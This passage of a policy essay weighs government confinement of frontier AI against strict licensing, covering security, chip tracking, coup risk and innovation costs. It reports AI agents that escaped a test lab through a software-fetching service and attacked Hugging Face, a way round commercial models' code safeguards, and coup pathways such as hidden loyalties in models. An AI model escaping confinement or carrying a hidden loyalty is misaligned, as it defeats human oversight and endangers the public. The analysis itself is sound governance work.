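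The incident is only weak evidence against a sealed facility, because AISI's laboratory was not one. A facility built for confinement would have no connection to the internet. OpenAI's agents got out through a service that fetched software from outside, but staff at a sealed site could load checked copies by hand instead. Agents might still take over the site's internal network, but they could not then attack Hugging Face. A company could seal its own test site in the same way.

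A government's clearest advantage is its knowledge of spies. In November 2024 Harris and Harris toured a large AI data centre with former special forces operators, who quickly found a way to disable a $2 billion facility for $20,000 to $30,000. The centre's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. One operator said that simple, cheap additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack. The owners needed people trained to carry out such attacks to point this out. Those people were inspecting a private building, however, which suggests that a government could lend companies much of this expertise.

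A new government site would also inherit many existing weaknesses. Harris and Harris report that most electrical substations contain Chinese-made parts that someone could use for sabotage. One Taiwanese company makes 70% of the small controllers that manage servers even when the machines are off, and they expect China to target it. Replacing such suppliers would take years, so if a crisis led Congress to create a national project quickly, its builders would have to use much of the equipment that companies use now.

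Employees could still steal from a government site. After Edward Snowden copied secret files from the National Security Agency, the agency began requiring two authorised people to approve sensitive tasks. Spies in the wartime bomb project and the forgotten smallpox vials are also reasons not to assume that official custody is reliable.

Giving customers access to the model creates another weakness. Sella Nevo, lead author of the RAND report, told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers cannot extract sensitive information, including the weights. Belfield's plan would keep the weights at the site but sell access to the model, so it would lose some of the protection of confinement.

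Finally, officials could conceal accidents at a secret site. Hugging Face detected the July attack and published its findings before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. If a secret government project attacked a company, the victim might still notice, but officials could classify the cause. A government that runs the laboratory also has to judge the safety of its own work, a conflict of interest that damaged confidence in the Atomic Energy Commission.

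On this evidence, a government facility would probably do better against foreign spies, but there is little reason to think it would be better at controlling its own models.

### Finding research elsewhere

An American confinement law could probably stop large training runs in the United States, because few companies can afford them and their data centres are hard to hide, but it could not stop them abroad. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to match its own models' hacking ability soon. Open models were only months behind closed ones in cyber skills, so the law's protection would probably be brief.

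The July incidents showed how little an American rule would cover. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the malicious code it needed to submit, so it ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. The Indian Express reports that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, is among the companies that have disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents.

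Confinement could slow foreign developers if much of their progress comes from stolen American research. Harris and Harris think an advance at an American laboratory may reach the Chinese government before it reaches the US government. But they call China's laboratories genuine contenders even without espionage. If they are right on both points, confinement would lengthen America's lead without stopping equivalent research in China.

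An agreement between the United States and China could achieve more, because both governments could track chips. Plan A's forecasters expect inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. Suppose the world has 10 million chips like Nvidia's H100, each of which does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The missing 150,000 could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in

10²⁶ ÷ (150,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁶ seconds

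or about 19 days, if someone gathered them in one place. A single run is only a small part of a research programme, but the calculation shows that a secret project could build at least one powerful model despite very good inspections.

A lower threshold is harder to enforce. A thousand H100s would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price Scher and colleagues cite. They could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most MAGIC would allow outside its own facility, in about 29 days. Inspectors would have to find clusters small enough for a medium-sized company to buy. As training methods improve, each hidden cluster could also produce a better model.

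Researchers can also move. AI Frontiers cites figures showing that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China, judging by where they earned their first degrees. Government background checks can take months or years, and many of these people might never pass. Harris and Harris see staff with ties to China as a serious security risk, so a secure project would have to accept that risk or exclude many of the people it needed.

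People excluded by the checks could take their skills to another country, as could people who passed but disliked the conditions. Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that if engineers had to live in rural North Dakota, they would join a start-up instead. Confinement would make such a start-up illegal in the United States, but not in a country outside the agreement. The rule could therefore lead skilled researchers to join the equivalent research elsewhere that it is meant to stop.

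The fourth premise is plausible within one country for a short time. For it to hold worldwide for years, governments would need China's cooperation, control of new chips, a compute threshold that falls over time, and some way to restrict new training methods.

### One state with the strongest AI

The last premise compares two dangers that nobody can measure well. In their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought explained how control of advanced AI could help a small group seize a country. A leader who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and those people can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, the leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

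The report identifies three ways AI could make a coup possible. Developers could make AI systems loyal to a particular leader instead of to the law. Someone could give a system a loyalty hidden from its other users. Or a small group could have exclusive access to abilities that would help in a coup, such as strategy or hacking.

Confinement would create the third condition on purpose. Only people at the government site could use the strongest models, and whoever commanded the site would decide how the models were used. Courts and legislators would have few ways to check that use, especially if the work were secret. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could refuse to allow mass surveillance of Americans because it was a separate company. If the models belonged to a government project, an official who objected could resign but could not keep the models from the government.

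Leaving AI development to companies does not eliminate the risk of a coup. The coups report also considers company leaders as possible plotters, since they control training and could hide a loyalty in a model that the whole government later adopts. Elected officials at least answer to voters and courts. A public site with several independent overseers might therefore be safer than a company with one dominant executive and no outside inspection.

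In a 2024 essay on whether there should be just one Western AGI project, Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that merging the projects would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. They thought the effect on security was unclear because a single project might be easier to protect, but foreign spies would also have more reason to attack it. The government could also help several companies with their security.

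They were also unsure about races between developers. Competing companies have a reason to release or test a model before they understand it. A company can slow down alone, as OpenAI did when it put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold after the July incident, but it then risks losing customers to companies that continue. A single national project would remove that pressure at home because it would have no domestic rivals.

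A government project would still have foreign rivals. If a government gathered its best chips and researchers at a guarded site, other states might reasonably conclude that it was building a weapon, and speed up their own work. Harris and Harris's proposal would make this conclusion hard to avoid, because they want a national project to be part of an intelligence effort that disrupts similar projects in rival countries. They also expect those rivals to attack American data centres. Companies' data centres are already targets, but an attack on a government site would be much more likely to lead to a military response.

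A large lead could leave time for safety work. A project a year ahead of its rivals could spend six months on it and still finish first. Confinement might lengthen the lead by pooling chips and reducing theft, or shorten it by excluding foreign researchers and provoking China to invest more. Even with a long lead, those in charge would have to choose to use the time for safety.

An international site would reduce the danger that one state dominates. Members would also have less reason to steal research, because they would already share it. But the site would need rules about who could command the models. A member could also copy the weights, leave, and start a race with a much stronger model than it had before. If China stayed out, the most important rivalry would remain.

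Harris and Harris, who want America to stay ahead, acknowledge that ordinary checks and balances were not designed for superintelligence. They recommend something like the chain of command for nuclear weapons, so that no person or small group could use superintelligence alone. But nuclear controls govern a few rare decisions, while staff might use an AI system thousands of times a day. Overseers would need automatic logs and limits built into the models, and would have to trust whoever built those controls.

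The fifth premise is therefore hardest to defend for a secret national project whose leader also controls the police and army. It is easier to defend for a site that answers to several governments or to separate branches of one government, but nobody has yet shown that such an arrangement would keep working in a crisis.

### What the site adds to a strict licence

Much of the appeal of confinement comes from strict security, which a government could also demand from private laboratories. Comparing confinement with a licence that imposes the same rules would show what the government facility itself adds. Under such a licence, a company would keep its weights and most dangerous tests on sealed computers, have its staff vetted, monitor every agent and let resident inspectors see its records. American defence contractors already do classified work in their own guarded buildings.

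| Safeguard | What a strict licence can require | What a government site could change |
|---|---|---|
| No internet connection for dangerous work | The same sealed systems | Little or nothing |
| Stopping a dangerous run | A duty to stop, with inspectors present | Officials can stop it without ordering a company to act |
| Defence against spies | Vetting, inspections and warnings from intelligence agencies | Agencies guard the site directly |
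| Places to protect | One or more for each licensed company | One, or a few |
| Commercial pressure | Heavy penalties for cutting corners | Less need to sell, but possibly more military pressure |
| Independent oversight | A regulator judges a separate company | The state judges itself unless it creates a separate overseer |

The licence could also focus on the small part of the work that needs the most protection. Nevo told AI Frontiers that level 5 would not require a whole organisation to work in a sealed building, because most employees do not need direct access to the full weights of a frontier model. A government might guard a vault holding the weights and let companies' researchers run approved experiments on them. That would protect the weights from theft without putting all the research under state control.

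If no company could meet the strict standard, the licence would stop frontier training in private laboratories, and a government site might be the only way to continue. Unless other countries were about to overtake the United States, the licence would then be safer than the government site, because nobody would be training the dangerous model.

The number of places to protect is a real advantage of the site. Suppose five companies each have a 2% chance a year of a disastrous theft or escape. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

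1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

If a strict licence halved each company's risk, the total would fall to about 4.9%. A single government site with the same rules and the same 1% risk would lower it to 1%. The inputs are invented, but they separate two effects. The first reduction comes from better security, and the second comes from having one site instead of five.

The site could lose this advantage if it attracted much more determined attackers. In this example, it would be no safer than the five licensed companies if its risk rose to 4.9%. A failure there could also be worse, since a thief might get the results of the whole country's research at once. Three foreign laboratories with a 2% risk each would together add a 5.9% chance of disaster, which neither American rule would reduce.

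A legislature could get most of the benefit of fewer sites by granting only two licences. If each company had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 2%. The two companies could still race each other, and they would hold a great deal of power. But each could check the other's safety claims, and a government that wanted help with something illegal would need at least one of them to agree.

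## What each degree of control costs innovation

Rules on frontier AI can delay new models, add fixed compliance expenses, reduce competition, and prevent outsiders from doing some research. Granting only two licences, for example, would leave customers with two suppliers of the best new models. Customers also wait longer for products when rules cause delay, while developers pay for compliance staff and university scientists may never get access to models they wanted to study.

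| Degree of control | Delay | Fixed expense | Fewer competitors | Lost outside research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Little or none | Small, for covered developers | Unlikely | None; outsiders learn more |
| Mandatory testing | Weeks or months for customers, if tests start late | Larger, for developers | Possible, if testers are scarce | Little |
| Power to block a release | Long, but only for blocked models | Mostly legal fees | Possible, if officials favour some companies | Studies that need a blocked model |
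| Licence to train | Before each run, for developers and then customers | Large, for every applicant | Likely | Large experiments by anyone without a licence |
| Government orders to private laboratories | Sudden, for customers | Hard to predict | Possible, since rivals may escape the order | Depends on the order |
| Confinement | Until the site releases something | Taxpayers may pay for the site | One project, or a few | Most work on frontier models |
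| Prohibition | Until the law changes | Small | Nobody may compete | All work on the banned systems |

### How far a reviewed model falls behind

Delay is easier to measure in capability than in money. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated for METR that the length of task a model can complete half the time doubles every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Most of the tasks involve software. During a review, the frontier moves by a factor of

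2^(days of review ÷ 110)

The length of tasks that the newest models can do grows by a factor of about 1.2 during a 30-day review and 1.8 during a 90-day one. If the reviewed model could do 20-hour tasks at the start, the newest models elsewhere could do 24-hour tasks after 30 days and 35-hour tasks after 90.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's trend to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The task lengths were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The review calculation needs only the doubling time, and a 10% change would put the 90-day factor between about 1.7 and 1.9. But the doubling time could be wrong if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled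 than those it timed on the easier ones, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

These factors measure how far a model falls behind, not how much anyone loses. The model is as useful after 90 days as it was before. While customers wait, they lose the difference in value between it and the model they already have. Suppose they would pay a developer $1 billion a month for the new model and now pay it $800 million a month for the old one. A three-month wait costs the developer $600 million in revenue, and customers lose whatever the new model would have been worth to them beyond the extra price.

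Performance at real work may also improve more slowly than benchmark scores. Naam argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google, and attributes the gap to everyday research being messier than test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. At that pace, a 90-day delay would leave a team with agents whose success rate is about ten percentage points lower, so the team would have to finish about ten more of every 100 such tasks itself. The loss would vary by job. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users.

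A release review doesn't slow the developer's own researchers if they can use the model during the review. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and METR relied on informal polls and interviews. But if the true difference is even a fraction of this, a rule that delays release but doesn't cover internal use will widen the developer's lead over everyone who has to wait.

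A wait before training can slow innovation more than an equally long wait before release. If every model spends 90 days in review while its developer trains the next one, the public gets each model 90 days later, but progress continues at the same rate. If a developer that needs six months to train each model must also wait three months for permission to start, then over three years it will finish four models instead of six. It could avoid this slowdown by applying for the next licence while the current model is still training, provided the regulator accepts applications that early.

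Release reviews can also overlap with other work, so only the part that runs past the planned launch date causes delay. A 90-day review that starts 60 days before launch delays it by 30 days, which reduces the factor from 1.8 to 1.2. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's Model 2 finished training in July and was still unreleased when METR published its findings on November 5. A 90-day review starting on July 31 would have ended on October 29, in time for a November release. Reviewers who start earlier see a less finished model, so they would have to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

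Delaying a model does not always delay its benefits. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Their example is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. A three-month wait for a better model delays no patient if doctors already have more candidate drugs than they can test, but patients will wait three months longer if a laboratory has no candidate until the model finds one.

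Kapoor and colleagues would therefore ask how to make drug testing itself faster. A reform that cut one year from the trials would save patients about four times the delay that a 90-day review could cause. They accept that slowing change can give people time to shape a technology, but not that existing arrangements are worth preserving for their own sake, and they cite the resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They would also put much more effort into resilience, which imposes almost none of the four costs on AI developers, although measures such as securing a hospital's computers still cost money.

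### What drug approval and nuclear power suggest

For half a century, economists have studied the harm done by delays to new drugs. Before 1962, American companies had to show only that a new drug was safe. A law passed that year required them to show that it also worked. In 1973, Sam Peltzman used data from before the law to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it, and concluded that the law had cut the number by more than half. His estimate also includes the effect of anything else that changed at about the same time, such as a shortage of easy discoveries. Research productivity also fell in Britain, where the law did not apply, though by less.

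The best-known case of approval preventing harm came just before that law. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence. In other countries it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

In 2005, Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues tried to measure both the benefits and the harms of a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers in exchange for faster decisions. They estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To find an upper limit for the harm, they looked at drugs that companies had submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons. Those drugs had caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life.

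The lesson about staffing applies to AI. If a shortage of examiners causes the delay, funding more examiners can shorten it without lowering the standard. The estimates of harm are much harder to transfer. Nobody can count the people a regulator saved by preventing a pandemic in the way that doctors can count the patients a bad drug injures. A single catastrophe could also outweigh decades of benefits from faster releases.

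Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, doubts that AI approval would provide much protection. Like Carpenter and Ezell, he thinks a model is a much less fixed product than a drug, and he adds that safety tests before release are unlikely to work because the risks are so broad. If he is right, customers would wait longer for new models and get little protection in return. He is too pessimistic about cyberattacks, since tests on AISI's simulated networks clearly distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, but he may be right about loss of control.

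Nuclear power shows how strict licensing can harm people who never deal with the regulator. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) says that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people who would have lived longer if regulation had not made nuclear energy uncompetitive. That claim attributes the high cost of nuclear plants to regulation, but construction and financing problems also raised it. The comparison also fits a long ban on AI better than a 90-day review, because people without nuclear power burned coal for decades, whereas a review would leave people using the previous model for three months.

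Winter and Bullock oppose drug-style licensing for now, partly because rules are hard to remove. They want governments to hire experts, gather information and prepare flexible legal powers so that officials can act if a serious danger appears. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and developers would lose very little time. The approach depends on officials recognising the danger early enough to use those powers.

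### The price of complying

Paperwork burdens developers much less than delay does. California's SB 53 probably adds little to what leading developers already do. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a developer meets the law's publication requirement if its system or model cards already include the required information.

Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that officials expected to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). At $100.61 an hour, the wage that economists advising California used for lawyers, this would cost each company roughly $33,500.

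Three trade associations told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. One technology executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. These answers are only a rough check, and he treats them that way. Official estimates can be wrong in either direction. Federal auditors found one estimate, for another programme, that was as much as $270 million too low, and another that was more than 12 million hours too high. Even $815,500 is under 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue at which SB 53's heaviest duties begin.

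Testing costs more than reporting. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of meeting a strict draft of the EU's rules, which required internal and external evaluations, technical documentation and a quality management system. It assumed a developer would hire five extra people for at least three months, at San Francisco salaries. The total was about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.34% of the investment in the model, and €1.4 million for one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, or 0.07% of the investment.

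These percentages are probably too low. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, and it assumed a mature market in which outside evaluations were as routine as product audits. It also divided the cost by the full price of the chips, which developers can reuse for later models. Belfield estimates that GPT-4's training run alone cost $41 million. The Future Society's compliance costs for GPT-4, about €1 million, would be between 2% and 3% of that. The final AI Act also differs from the draft, so the estimate is useful mainly as an indication of scale. It would have to be several hundred times too low for compliance to cost as much as the $600 million lost to delay in the earlier example.

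Rules on particular uses can require much more compliance work in total because they cover so many businesses. California's privacy law applies to 52,326 businesses, according to the official count that Rinehart cites. If each spent the 120 hours that officials expected on its first risk assessment, the total would be about 6.3 million hours, more than 1,200 times the estimate for the frontier reporting rule.

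### What China's filing system shows

China already requires companies to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before they offer a generative AI service to the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser, citing the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, report that more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. The rules for generative AI date from 2023, so the agency averaged roughly 20 to 30 models a month.

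Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. The evidence supports this, since Chinese developers came close to the frontier while the rule was in force. But it cannot show that the rule did little to slow innovation, because nobody knows how the industry would have done without it. The number of completed filings also leaves out how long companies waited and how many abandoned their applications.

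China's review system is also a poor guide to how long a serious safety test would take. The reviews enforce controls on content, and most of the 700 models were far from the frontier. An American agency might examine only a few dozen frontier models each year, but it would need much longer to test whether each one could break into a defended network. Because the Chinese rule covers public services, its record is little help in estimating how much restrictions on training or internal use would hinder innovation.

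### Would licences protect the biggest companies?

Fixed costs weigh most heavily on small companies. In The Future Society's estimates, the larger of two models takes 33 times as much investment as the smaller but only 1.7 times as much compliance work, so compliance costs are 19 times as large a share of investment for the smaller model's developer.

Waiting for a licence could hurt a start-up much more than an established company. A start-up with $100 million that spends $10 million a month would use up 30% of its money during a 90-day wait, before it had sold anything, while an established company would keep earning from its existing models. Large companies might therefore support a licence that slowed them down, as long as it slowed new competitors more.

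Defenders of regulation reply that a high threshold spares small firms. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses requiring developers to present a structured argument that a model is safe enough. It notes that the rule would probably cover only companies that could afford to comply, because frontier development is so expensive. SB 53 applies the same principle. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) notes that a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. Regular updates matter because a fixed compute threshold gradually covers smaller companies as computing gets cheaper.

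This reply deals with the burden on small firms better than with the lack of competition. A threshold exempts a company only until it becomes a serious rival to the leaders, and then the full cost applies. But by then the company is spending so much that testing costs hardly matter. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. *Certified Safe* (2024) reports that the largest investment in training a model rose from $600,000 in 2017 to over $100 million by 2024. This increase, which no country's licensing system caused, has done far more to keep newcomers out than an extra €1 million of paperwork would.

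The claim that regulation favours incumbents is strongest when officials have wide discretion. A training licence may depend on an examiner's judgement of an unfamiliar method, and examiners will know the leading companies' methods best. Published standards and a fixed deadline for decisions would reduce this advantage.

In an R Street Institute essay, Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns companies outright, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He describes markets as a process of discovery in which companies try many ideas, customers reject most of them, and nobody can know the winners beforehand. He argues that government control would cut this process short.

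Thierer's argument is most convincing against confinement, and against training licences that require approval of a method before anyone has tried it. American officials, for example, would hardly have picked DeepSeek to build a model as efficient as R1. The argument is much weaker against disclosure rules or a common test, which leave companies free to choose their methods, and Thierer accepts regulations that apply generally. Markets are also better at discovering what customers want than at protecting everyone else. A customer who wants a better coding assistant has little reason to pay extra to make it less useful for attacking strangers' computers.

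Some rules might even speed up adoption. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a country will succeed with AI by spreading it widely and safely through industry, and that sensible regulation creates the trust this requires. They admit that heavy-handed rules can protect incumbents, and they cite Europe's lack of frontier companies as a warning, though they attribute this partly to limited venture capital.

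The claim that regulation speeds adoption by building trust is plausible but needs better evidence. A hospital may buy a model sooner if an independent examiner has checked it, just as a doctor prescribes an approved drug without running a private trial. But a review for biological weapons doesn't show whether the model reads scans accurately. Testing the model on the hospital's own tasks would probably increase adoption more. Unpredictable control can also destroy trust, as foreign customers' reaction to the June directive suggests.

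### Lost products and pooled computers

Under confinement, companies would lose sales of new frontier models unless the government site released them. They could keep selling weaker ones, so the loss would start small and grow as the site's models improved. A survey by OpenAI of its own researchers gives some idea of how much people who depend on frontier tools value them. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for another three months. On a separate question about staff, the median answer was 40% of the team. These results are weak evidence about accountants or nurses, and confinement would leave existing agents in use. But the answers suggest that skilled users would give up a great deal to keep the best tools.

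A government research site that sold little would also need taxpayers to replace the money that now comes from sales and from investors who expect products. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the largest AI and cloud companies to spend about $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, about 30 times Hammond's estimate of the Manhattan Project's cost. A research site would need less, because much of that money buys computers for serving customers. Koonin thinks no government could keep up severe restraint for long, because doctors, farmers and software developers would all want the benefits of AI.

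The loss of open publication is harder to estimate. Koonin notes that the main ideas behind current models, including the transformer (the network design most of them use) and the methods for training models from human feedback, were all published openly. Competitors, universities and safety researchers built on them. If a secret site made the next discovery of that importance, only its own staff could improve on it or find its flaws. A site could publish its safety research and keep its training methods secret, but a finding often belongs in both categories.

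Pooling computers at a public site could help academics, since universities can seldom afford frontier research now. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of AI models in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, which comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. A public site could give visiting academics that much access, if its security rules allowed them in. It could also reduce the work that companies now duplicate, and bring together specialists who now cannot discuss their methods because they work for rival companies. But security checks would exclude some of the best researchers, and others would refuse to work there.

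Belfield projects that a future frontier cluster might cost $100 billion and use 3 to 8 gigawatts of electricity, which is another reason to pool resources. But the 2026 infrastructure budget alone would pay for seven such clusters, so private companies can evidently raise the money. More computing power may also matter less than it seems. According to the Indian Express, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's recent acceleration.

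The benefit of a merger is also temporary. If five equal companies combined their chips, they could train one model with five times as much compute. At the sixfold annual improvement in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, better methods alone would provide the same gain in

log 5 ÷ log 6 ≈ 0.9 years

or about 11 months. At the older estimate of threefold a year, it would take about 18 months. If secrecy and the loss of rival research groups set back the site's methods by more than that, it would end up with worse models than the separate companies would have built.
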